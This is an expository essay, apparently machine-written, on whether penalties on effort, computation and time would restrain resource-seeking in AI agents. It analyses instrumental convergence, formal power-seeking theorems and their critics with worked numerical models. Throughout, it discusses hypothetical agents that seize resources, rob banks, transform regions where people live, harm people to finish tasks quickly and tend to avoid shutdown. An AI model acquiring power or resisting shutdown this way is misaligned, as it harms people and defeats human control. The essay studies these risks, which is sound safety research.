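# Whether effort and time costs limit resource-seeking in artificial agents

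## Why an agent might seek resources, and why a cost on effort might stop it

In both artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. For example, a woman who buys a plane ticket to visit her brother abroad wants the ticket because it helps her see him. Resource-seeking is a kind of instrumental behaviour in which an agent acquires money, computing power, tools, access or influence to help it achieve some further goal.

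Resource-seeking worries some AI researchers because it seems to depend little on an agent's final goal. A machine with a harmless goal might still take computers, money or energy that people need. One proposed remedy is to penalize the agent for effort, computation or time, so that taking more than it needs isn't worthwhile. The obvious objection is that such a penalty also gives the agent a reason to acquire whatever makes its later work easier or faster.

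### Instrumental goals and the convergence claim

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He reasoned that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy, and that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, quotes that line and builds its main example on it.

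Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power to run its algorithms and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro concluded that this innocuous goal would motivate the robot to break into other people's computers and rob banks, because nothing in the goal counts against either.

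Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns without feeling a drive to do so, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A machine could seek resources in the same way.

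In Arbital's more exact version of the claim, an agent will use every joule of energy it can reach if, for every plan open to it, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. (Expected utility is the average value of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.) A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible meets this condition, since more energy always means a few more paperclips. But the condition leaves out the effort of getting the extra joule. If that effort counts against a plan, the extra joule must add more value than the effort subtracts, and for some goals it won't.

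Arbital also points out that a resource is worth seeking only if it is a better way to reach the goal than the alternatives, after counting what the agent must give up to obtain it. In its example, a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than doing nothing, but nobody should buy it when the same trip is available for $400.

Philosophers have since questioned whether an agent will pursue a resource just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He doubts that either the informal arguments or the mathematical theorems about power-seeking support a claim strong enough to predict catastrophe. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,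 tested the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory, assigning an agent's desires at random, and found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, one towards preserving the agent's present desires. Effort costs are another reason an agent might not pursue a useful resource, since getting it may not be worth the effort.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

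Arbital describes two ways a program might come to seek computing power. It might understand that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals on more hardware. Or its programmers might add hardware, its results might improve, and the improvement might reinforce whatever behaviour accompanied it. The second way does not require this understanding, and it is roughly how reinforcement learning works.

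In reinforcement learning, the world is in some state at each time step. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, which can be negative. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from the start to some ending event such as a lost game or a reached target. The return is the total reward over the episode, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return the agent can expect. Designers often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay:

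G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies ten steps off counts for about 3.5 now.

*The Information Complexity of Navigating with Momentum* gives a very simple example. The states are positions along a line, and the agent can move one position left or right. Every action costs 1, and there is no discounting. Suppose the target is five positions to the right and the episode ends there. Walking straight to it gives a return of −5, while taking one step left first gives −7. An agent that learns from these returns will learn to walk straight to the target, even though the set-up includes no rule about short routes.

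### The forms a cost can take

A general way to write the objective of an agent that pays for effort and time is

J = V − λE − cT

where V is the value the agent achieves, E is the effort or computation it spends, and T is the number of time steps until the episode ends. The effort price λ is how much value the agent gives up for each unit of effort. If λ is 0.5, an extra unit of effort has to bring in more than half a unit of value, or save something else worth as much, before the agent will spend it. The step penalty c does the same job for time. In Omohundro's chess robot both are zero.

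That robot does use electricity, and somebody pays for it. A cost is metered if the agent's objective counts it and unmetered if the objective leaves it out, as it does the robot's electricity bill. Unmetered costs can still affect behaviour, since a robot with a flat battery cannot win games, but they do so only through V.

Designers, and evolution, have several ways of making an agent pay:

- A step penalty takes off the same amount for every time step until the episode ends, whatever the agent does. Standing still costs as much as running.
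- An action cost depends on which action the agent takes, or how forcefully. Standing still may be free. In the line example every step is a move and every move costs 1, so there is no telling a step penalty from an action cost. Give the agent a free "stay" action and the two come apart, because an agent that pays only for moving can wait as long as it likes.
- A price on computation charges for thinking. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation (2025)* reports experiments in which agents saw the cost of their computation and could control when they used it. They played the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test suite. With the same compute budget for training, they did better on 75% of the games and used 33 times less compute on average. Those figures are about thrift with the computation an agent already has. Whether the same agent would go after a faster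 computer, given the chance, is a separate matter.
- Discounting subtracts nothing. It shrinks whatever comes later, and that includes later costs as well as later rewards.
- A hard deadline leaves time free up to a limit and allows nothing after it. Some limit of this kind is hard to do without. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that an actual agent built to the definition of AIXI, a theoretical model of perfect intelligence with no constraints on time or space, would compute forever and never act. They contrast it with Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality, from 1995, in which a policy runs on a particular machine for a fixed slice of real time at each step, say a hundredth of a second.
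- A learned effort signal is what animals have. Nobody writes a value of λ into a rat. Its brain has to estimate from experience how hard an action will be and whether the outcome is worth it, and the estimate can change.

A step penalty, an action cost and a computation penalty all fit the formula unchanged. Discounting rescales each term by when it occurs, a deadline caps T, and a learned effort signal makes λ vary with experience. These differences matter because a cost that discourages one kind of acquisition can have no effect on another.

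### Two rival claims

The restraint claim runs as follows.

1. Acquiring a resource takes effort or time.
2. The agent's objective subtracts effort and time.
3. So every acquisition begins with a loss, and the agent will acquire less than it would if effort and time were free.

Bostrom argues that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or of turning raw resources into useful infrastructure, may often find it "not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. He also argues that even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit to check and recheck its count, provided that doing so carries no relevant cost. Similarly, he says an agent may prefer to have less knowledge where acquiring it takes time and effort. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of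 its own brain.

Arbital allows a similar exception. An agent might acquire only the minimum it needs for its task if it is penalized for its impact and its goals can be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region. This is weaker support than it looks, because the exception requires bounded goals as well as the penalty, and the penalty applies to the agent's effects on the world, which can sometimes be very large even when the effort is very small. Neither source shows that a penalty on effort is enough by itself.

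The incentive claim starts from the same kind of agent and arrives at the opposite result.

1. Some resources reduce the effort or time that later work takes.
2. The agent's objective subtracts effort and time.
3. So those resources are worth more to this agent than to one for which effort and time are free, and it will acquire more of them.

The core of this argument comes from Omohundro's account of efficiency. A chess robot has to find and install a better search algorithm only once, and the benefits last for the rest of its working life, so the sooner it makes the improvement the better. Omohundro (2008), the published version of the original paper, gives the same reason for self-improvement in general: changes an agent makes to its own software or physical structure can bring huge benefits because they last forever. Arbital advises that an agent that is going to think about technology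 at all should do it early, so that the effort behind an invention is spread over more uses. Bostrom extends the pattern to outer space, where an agent that built and launched a single self-reproducing probe could in time gain a large part of the observable universe. His argument is relevant to both sides of this dispute because it depends heavily on the cost of acquiring resources.

Omohundro's argument does not directly establish the incentive claim, though, because his robot has no effort cost λ. It economizes because energy and computation are scarce and every joule it saves can go towards winning more games. An effort cost would give an agent a reason to economize even where electricity was plentiful and there were no more games to win. That seems a fair extension of his reasoning. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also said that a self-improving system will have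 an incentive to remove its own irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources.

A cost on effort may not stop an agent from seeking resources if it can delegate the work. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on agents that stop at good enough, compares the problem to a sufficiently clever human who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort. If the objective penalizes only the agent's own effort, its helper can do any amount of work without adding to the penalty.

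The line example can support either claim, depending on where the target is. In this version, a bicycle is one position to the left of the start, a cyclist can cover up to three positions per action, and each action has a cost of 1. If the target is five positions to the right of the start, walking takes five actions, while stepping back for the bicycle and riding takes three, so the agent will fetch the bicycle. If the target is one position to the right, walking takes one action and the detour takes two, so the same agent will ignore the bicycle. If actions had no cost, the agent would have no reason to prefer one route over the other in either case.

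Both claims rest on the same second premise, but the restraint claim covers only the effort of acquiring a resource, and the incentive claim covers only the effort the resource would save. The restraint conclusion follows only if acquiring the resource takes more effort than it would save over all the agent's remaining work. The incentive conclusion follows only if the agent has enough work ahead for the savings to exceed the effort of acquiring the resource, and if the effort saved would otherwise have been the agent's own.

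## When acquiring a resource saves more effort than it costs

Suppose a warehouse robot has N loads to deliver. Each delivery is worth V and takes e units of effort if the robot carries the load itself. The robot can also build a cart first, which takes K units of effort once and lowers the effort of every delivery from e to e′. If effort has a price λ and time is free, the robot's three options have these values:

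- doing nothing: 0
- carrying the loads: N(V − λe)
- building the cart and using it: N(V − λe′) − λK

If the robot is going to deliver the loads in any case, the cart is the better choice when λN(e − e′) > λK. Dividing both sides by λ leaves

N(e − e′) > K

Whether a robot gives up a lot of value or very little for each unit of effort, it will make the same decision about the cart, because building the cart takes effort and using it saves effort. The decision depends on how much work lies ahead. The break-even number, K/(e − e′), is how many deliveries the cart must serve before it has saved as much effort as it took to build.

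### A worked case

Suppose there are 100 loads to deliver, each worth 20. Carrying a load takes 10 units of effort without the cart and 1 with it, and building the cart takes 200. The cart therefore saves 9 units per load and makes up for the effort of building it after about 22 deliveries. Over all 100 deliveries, it reduces total effort from 1,000 units to 300.

| Effort price λ | Value without the cart | Value with the cart | What the robot does | What the cart adds |
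|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Delivers, with or without a cart | 0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,700 | Builds the cart | 700 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,400 | Builds the cart | 1,400 |
| 4 | −2,000 | 800 | Builds the cart | 800 |
| 6 | −4,000 | 200 | Builds the cart | 200 |
| 7 | −5,000 | −100 | Nothing | 0 |

When effort carries no penalty, the robot is indifferent to building the cart. At any positive penalty per unit of effort up to 2, it would deliver the loads with or without the cart, but it prefers to have the cart. Between 2 and about 6.7, it works only if it can get the cart, because the penalty for carrying the loads without it would exceed the reward for delivering them. Above about 6.7 it does nothing, so a penalty high enough to stop the robot from acquiring the cart also stops it from delivering the loads.

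Since λ cancels, it may look as though a higher price can't encourage acquisition either. It can, once the cart costs something besides effort. Suppose the cart uses materials that other people need, and the designer has fined the robot 1,000 units of value for taking them. At an effort price of 1 the cart adds only 700, so the robot leaves the materials alone and carries the loads. At a price of 2 the cart adds 1,400, and the robot pays the fine and takes them. Raising the price of effort has made the robot take something that it used to leave for others. (At a price of 4 the cart adds only 800, and the robot gives up on the job.)

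The condition also affects when the robot should build the cart. With 23 deliveries left, the cart would save 207 units of effort, slightly more than it takes to build. With 22 left, it would save only 198, which is less than it takes to build, so the robot should finish without it. Arbital's advice to invent things early rests on the same arithmetic. If the robot doesn't know how many deliveries remain, N becomes the expected number, which a deadline can make small.

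A resource with many uses passes the test more easily, because N is the total number of tasks the resource will help with. The cart helps only with deliveries, while money or computing power might help with nearly anything the robot does later.

When the amount of work is fixed, each effort-saving acquisition leaves less effort for the next one to save. Once the robot has its cart, the 100 deliveries take 100 units of effort in total. No further equipment can save more than that, so an improvement that takes 150 units to build isn't worth building.

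### Resources that save effort and resources that raise output

The cart is a cost-saving acquisition, since the loads are worth the same however they arrive. An output-raising acquisition lets the agent achieve more of its goal. Suppose the robot could install a camera that catches damaged goods and makes each delivery worth Δv more. If the robot will do the deliveries either way, it should acquire a resource when

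NΔv > λ(K − N(e − e′))

The left side is the extra value. The bracket on the right is the net effort, which is the effort needed to acquire the resource minus the effort it saves later.

Suppose the camera takes 200 units of effort to install, adds 2 to the value of each delivery and saves no effort. The extra value is 200 and the net effort is 200, so the robot installs the camera only if λ is below 1. Delivering loads without a cart or camera remains worthwhile until λ reaches 2. When λ is between 1 and 2, the robot therefore does its job and leaves the camera alone, as its designer intended.

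If the camera also saves 1 unit of effort per delivery, its net effort falls to 100 units, and the penalty per unit of effort needed to deter the robot from installing it rises to 2. The robot would stop working at that penalty anyway, so no penalty can deter it from installing the camera while leaving it willing to work. If the camera saves 2 units per delivery, its net effort is zero, and no penalty will make the robot prefer to work without it. Upkeep has the reverse effect. A camera that needs 1 unit of cleaning per delivery has a net effort of 300 units, and any penalty above two-thirds deters the robot from installing it.

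So a higher penalty on effort discourages an acquisition only if the resource takes more effort than it saves, and prevents it only if the penalty is high enough to outweigh the extra output. At λ = 0, as with Omohundro's chess robot, effort doesn't count against the gain, so the agent takes every resource with a positive Δv, however small. A modest penalty would stop the robot from acquiring the many resources that take a lot of work to get and improve its play very little.

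Many resources can be used either to save effort or to get better results. A faster computer lets a chess program find the same move with less work, or a better move with the same work. Predicting the effect of an effort penalty therefore requires knowing both what the resource is and how the agent would use it.

### Substituting one input for another

The robot's objective counts effort spent building the cart the same as effort spent carrying loads. If it counted only carrying, K would be zero in the objective, and the cart would reduce the total counted effort from the first delivery. The same would be true if a helper built the cart and the objective left out the helper's effort. When an objective counts one input but not another, an agent can lower its total by using more of the uncounted one.

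Time and machines are a simple example. A job needs W hours of work on one machine, and m machines sharing it equally finish in W/m hours. If each hour of waiting costs c and each machine costs p, the total cost is

cW/m + pm

Adding a machine reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at cW/m² = p, which gives

m = √(cW/p)

With W = 100 and both prices at 1, the agent uses 10 machines and finishes in 10 hours, at a total cost of 20. If the designer raises the price of time to 4, the agent finishes in 5 hours by doubling the number of machines to 20. If machines are free, the formula sets no limit, and the agent takes as many as it can get.

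If the designer multiplies both penalties by the same factor, the factor cancels and the agent still uses 10 machines. The factor affects only whether the job is worth doing. Suppose the job is worth 50 to the agent. Doubling both penalties raises the total penalty from 20 to 40, so the agent still does the job. Tripling them raises the total to 60, and the agent gives up the job.

The effect of a penalty also depends on what it applies to. Suppose the designer penalizes each hour that a machine runs, rather than each machine the agent acquires. Ten machines running for 10 hours and 20 machines running for 5 hours both use 100 machine-hours, so the penalty is the same and doesn't discourage the agent from acquiring the extra ten. To limit the number of machines, the designer has to penalize holding a machine.

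### A formal model of resource extraction

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to state Omohundro's argument about resources mathematically. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the regions, not on time or effort, so λ and c are both zero.

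Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that extra resources are "never detrimental" under these assumptions, because they can only widen the agent's choices. In their model, acquiring a resource uses up nothing but other resources. A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later replace. The formal definition is stricter than this example, since it requires every step to return what it used.

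They then prove three results about an agent that could extract resources from a region by means of a cheap lunch:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves spare, then at least one optimal plan includes extraction.
2. If the extracted resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan includes extraction.
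3. If the agent does care about the region, every optimal plan still includes extraction, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

The first result describes a tie, like the robot's indifference to the cart when effort carries no penalty. Any penalty on effort would break the tie in favour of leaving the region alone, unless the extracted resources saved effort elsewhere. The other two results would need a stronger condition, because the gain elsewhere would also have to exceed the penalty on the net effort, which is the same inequality that applies to acquisitions that raise output.

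The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how much depends on effort being free. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region except perhaps one. If the region does count, the agent still burns its 0s or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one. Either way, the agent transforms the region, and people living there who wanted something else would not get it.

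A penalty on effort changes this result. Suppose that each burn and each change takes one unit of effort, that a new 1 is worth 1, and that the agent starts with no energy. Each new 1 then takes two units of effort. If the penalty is 0.6 per unit, the agent loses 1.2 for each gain of 1, so it leaves every bit as it found it. Now suppose the agent can spend 50 units of effort to build a machine that does the burning. With 1,000 bits in the region to burn and 1,000 zeros elsewhere to change, the total effort is 1,050 units. The penalty is then 630 against a gain of 1,000, so it no longer stops the agent, which builds the machine and has it burn all 1,000 bits.

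Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognize that the effort of extracting resources matters. They argue that anyone who claims a superintelligent machine with no preferences about people would leave them alone has to show that the resources in the region humans occupy aren't worth the effort of taking. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the biomass on an average square metre contains around 100 million joules of chemical energy. Pointing to richer supplies in the asteroid belt isn't enough either, since the agent could take those as well.

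These figures cover the energy gained, and the paper gives none for what it takes to gain it. Even a plan that returns more energy than it uses can take more effort than the surplus is worth to an agent with effort costs. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that people have readily gained a surplus from the biosphere. People have effort costs too, yet they have cleared forests and drained marshes, largely with saws, ploughs and engines that saved more effort than they took to make. This seems to me stronger evidence about agents with effort costs than the figures for sunlight.

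The same reasoning applies to trade. In the model, the agent trades with people only as long as trading brings in more than taking their resources by force. If the model included effort, the agent would also weigh the work each method takes. Force would be less attractive if people resisted, but more so if the agent already had machines that made resistance useless.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple. No real system can find the best of all possible plans, so the theorems describe only what a system would do if it could. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes computing power awkward to represent. To represent it, they suggest letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, though they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". Even with this change, acting more often would help the agent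 only if it led to a better final state, because the agent loses nothing by waiting.

### Thorstad's objections and a partial reply

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doesn't dispute the proofs, only their bearing on catastrophe. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning. The result about agents that do care concerns trade-offs, and most people sometimes move resources from one place to another, often rightly. He finds no argument in the model that an AI would make trade-offs large enough to disempower humanity.

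Thorstad also asks where the agent's weights come from. In the Bit Universe they are given, but he expects designers to put a large weight on the region where people live, so resources would flow into that region from the others. The original paper contains a partial answer, since even an agent that puts a large weight on a region fills it with 1s, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred. Thorstad replies that claims about how complicated human preferences are, and how little a machine's preferences would resemble them, go well beyond the theorems. That seems right, although his expectation about designers is also an assumption from outside the model.

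Another objection is that resource-seeking is a threat only if easy fixes would not prevent it. Thorstad suggests several fixes, such as making the agent averse to risk, or multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. Penalizing effort would be another simple fix. It deters extraction that takes a lot of work for a small gain, but as the machine in the Bit Universe shows, an agent that can make the work easier may extract the resources anyway.

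Thorstad's restatement of the model adds up the agent's utility over all the time steps, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state. In his version, the agent loses utility with each step of delay in reaching a good state. It would therefore have a reason to acquire machines that speed up its work, even if they made no difference to the final state. His objections don't depend on this change.

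In his 2026 paper, Thorstad focuses on a different theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and concludes that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about an agent's design and training. Assumptions about whether, and how heavily, the agent's objective penalizes effort and time would be of this kind.

The nearest thing to a reply is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025). Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, and notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on particular rules about regions and resources. He replaces these rules with decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices that lead to final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney then supposes that the agent's desires are random. If one position offers every option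 that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Gallow warned that a claim like this can be true by definition, since "cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable". Tarsney answers that his results also apply when gaining power has a cost. An agent will accept some cost or risk to reach a position that is strictly better for it. Suppose its present position is worth 0.5, a more powerful one is worth 0.6, and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. The agent should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below one in six. The theorem guarantees that the agent would accept some risk, but how much depends on what the agent wants.

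The theorem is harder to apply if the agent cares how much effort it has spent. Delivering the loads without spending effort on a cart is then a different outcome from delivering them after building one. Building the cart gives the robot new options but permanently rules out the first outcome, so its new position no longer includes everything the old one offered. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely if ever meet his conditions exactly, because most of them involve trade-offs. He also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown desires would choose.

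He thinks the theorem is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most of them would find it tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the costs of seeking power were very high. A penalty on effort may not deter them, because near-absolute power would make almost all of an agent's later work easier. An agent with enough work ahead could save many times the effort it spent gaining power, so raising λ would give it no reason to hold back. The risk of failure could still deter it, because an agent that fails has no later work in which to recover what it lost.

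## Goals that can be finished and goals that cannot

How much work an agent has left depends partly on whether its goal can be finished. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources or developing new technology would be irrational for this agent, because it would only keep the person waiting. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has a goal it can never finish, because it could always win another game.

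### When more certainty isn't worth the effort

Even a plan for a modest goal can go wrong, so an agent with such a goal still has some use for spare resources. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe two people on their way to an airport, one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money makes her plan robust, and Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable planners will seek this kind of power. Something else could always go wrong, so if effort has no downside for the agent, it always has a reason to prepare a little more.

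Suppose a goal is worth 1 if the agent achieves it and nothing otherwise, and that after r units of effort the chance of success is

P(r) = 1 − exp(−r)

One unit of effort gives a 63% chance of success, two give 86% and three give 95%. Each further unit removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure, so the chance of success never quite reaches 100%. If effort carries no penalty, the agent will go on forever, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

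An agent with an effort price λ maximizes 1 − exp(−r) − λr. A little more effort is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by more than it costs. The chance rises at a rate of exp(−r) per unit of effort, so the agent stops when exp(−r) = λ, which gives

r = ln(1/λ)

At λ = 0.01 the agent stops after 4.6 units of effort, with a 99% chance of success. If effort is ten times cheaper, it stops after 6.9 units, with a 99.9% chance. A designer could therefore set the price wrong by a factor of ten and change the agent's effort by only 2.3 units. (The same rule can tell an agent when to stop searching for a better plan.)

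The effort penalty also limits what the agent will acquire to make its work easier. At λ = 0.01, the agent gets 0.99 in expected value and loses 0.046 to the penalty, which leaves 0.944. No tool could raise this above 1, so no tool is worth more than 0.056 to the agent, or 5.6 units of effort. A tool that doubled the effect of all its effort would be worth about 2.5 units. The claim that effort penalties limit resource-seeking is most convincing here, because the agent has so little left to gain.

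Other curves give different stopping points. If the chance of success were r/(1 + r), which rises more slowly, the agent would stop after 9 units, with a 90% chance of success. Whatever the curve, an agent with this effort penalty will never choose a plan that takes more than 100 units of effort, because the penalty would exceed the value of certain success.

An agent with a difficult goal may spend much more than 5.6 units of effort, though still less than 100. Suppose ordinary methods give it only a 5% chance of success, however hard it tries. A resource that made success certain would then be worth at least 95 units of effort to it.

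Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Like fetching milk, curing cancer is a goal that can be finished, and both agents are trying to finish quickly. But fetching milk takes so little time that stopping to gather resources would delay it, while cancer research takes so long that gathering resources, even on a large scale, could shorten it. A penalty on time would therefore discourage the milk-fetching agent from seeking resources and encourage the cancer-curing agent to seek them.

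### Resources that grow

An agent whose goal has no upper limit can always gain from more resources, and some resources can be used to produce more. Money can earn interest, and factories can make parts for other factories.

Suppose an agent has a stock of resources that starts at 1 and grows by 5% each time step. The agent can stop at any time and receive a reward equal to the size of the stock, but each step before then incurs a penalty of 0.1. The first step adds 0.05 to the stock, which is less than the penalty, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would stop immediately.

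The table compares this with a charge of 6% of the stock the agent holds at the start of each step. Both charges reduce the agent's final score but not its stock.

| Steps before stopping | Size of stock | Score with a fixed penalty of 0.1 per step | Score with a charge of 6% of the stock per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
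| 20 | 2.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 27 | 3.73 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 11.47 | 6.47 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 131.50 | 121.50 | −25.10 |

With the fixed penalty, an agent that has at most 20 steps does best to stop at once. After 15 steps the stock is larger than 2, so each further step adds more than the 0.1 penalty and the agent starts to recover its losses. By step 27 it is better off than if it had stopped at once. An agent with 100 steps will accept the early losses and let the stock grow to the end.

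A larger fixed penalty only delays the point at which growth becomes worthwhile. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 moves that point from 27 steps to 49, and raising it to 1 moves it to 94. To deter growth over 100 steps, the designer would need a penalty of about 1.3 per step, which is more than the initial stock is worth. A penalty that large would also deter the agent from any ordinary task worth less than 1.3 per step.

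The proportional penalty stops growth at once. Each step adds 5% to the stock but incurs a penalty equal to 6% of it, so the agent loses by continuing whether the stock is 1 or 1,000. On the first step, this penalty is smaller than the fixed one, at 0.06 compared with 0.1.

A proportional charge works only if it exceeds the growth rate. With a 4% charge, the agent gains from every step. A 6% charge would also fail if the agent found an investment that grew by 7%. The designer also has to be able to measure the stock, including anything the agent holds through somebody else.

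A penalty on effort works like a penalty proportional to the size of a stock only if the effort of looking after the stock grows in proportion to its size. This is roughly true of a flock of sheep, since twice as many sheep need about twice as much care. It isn't true of a bank balance, because $2 million takes no more looking after than $1 million.

If the goal has a ceiling, even the fixed penalty is enough to stop the agent from growing its stock, however much time it has. Suppose the stock grows as before, but a final stock of size S gives the agent a 1 − exp(−S) chance of achieving something worth 1. The initial stock already gives a 63% chance, so growth can add at most 0.37. The penalty for four steps would be 0.4, which is more than this maximum, and the penalty for three would be 0.3, for a gain of only about 0.05.

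### What Turner and colleagues proved

Formal arguments about power-seeking usually leave out effort. One of the best-known examples is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). In its model, the agent collects the reward of the state it is in at each time step, and there is no penalty for moving between states. The paper examines which actions are optimal for most of the ways that rewards could be distributed among the states.

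In their main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't go back. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. The agent can stay in either place in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the best reward per step that the agent can get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has no choice of reward. A place in the right room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards. For an agent that doesn't discount the future, the place in the left room where it can stay has a power of 7/12.

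The proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes the left room better than the right room. Exchanging the two rooms' rewards place by place then makes the right room better. The reverse doesn't always work, because the right room has an option that the left room lacks. So among all the ways of distributing the same rewards, at least as many favour going right as going left.

A related theorem applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). These agents tend to end up where there are more places to stay, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In the example, the agent would choose shutdown only if it were better than at least three other places to stay, which happens less than a quarter of the time if the rewards are random.

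None of these theorems is about accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation from their results and note that the policies agents learn in practice are rarely optimal.

Including a cost that continues at every step would change the results, but a one-off cost makes no difference when γ = 1, because it averages out to zero over an unlimited future. An agent would therefore accept any finite amount of one-off effort, however large, to get into a slightly better room.

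Suppose that staying in the right room takes effort, which reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount per step, while shutdown takes no effort. If rewards are random and there is no penalty for effort, the agent prefers the right room to shutdown two-thirds of the time. With a penalty of about 0.17 per step, it prefers each option half the time. With a penalty of 0.3, it prefers the right room only 38% of the time.

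This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the rewards included a penalty for effort, the swaps would move that penalty too, and shutdown would sometimes be the option that takes effort. But whatever its goal, a machine needs energy and maintenance while running and very little of either when switched off. Counting every distribution of rewards equally ignores this difference.

Even without costs, the option that gives an agent more power isn't always the better one. Turner and colleagues give a case where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it.

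They also consider an agent that has to learn what its actions do. In one state, half of its actions lead to one outcome and half to another. A second state has three possible outcomes, but two of them each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. The second state has more power under the formal definition. But an agent that learns by trying things would almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it can do more from the first state. A penalty on computation would give it even less reason to search for them.

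### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad argues in his 2026 paper that people run together three different claims about something like money or power:

- It would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people rob banks for money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires showing that agents would try to take over the world, and that Turner and colleagues come closer to showing that agents avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent with catastrophic aims harder to stop, but it isn't evidence that the agent would have such aims.

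Gallow gives an example of the gap between the first two claims. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a great mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not spend a large part of her life getting rich. Her restraint depends entirely on the time and effort required.

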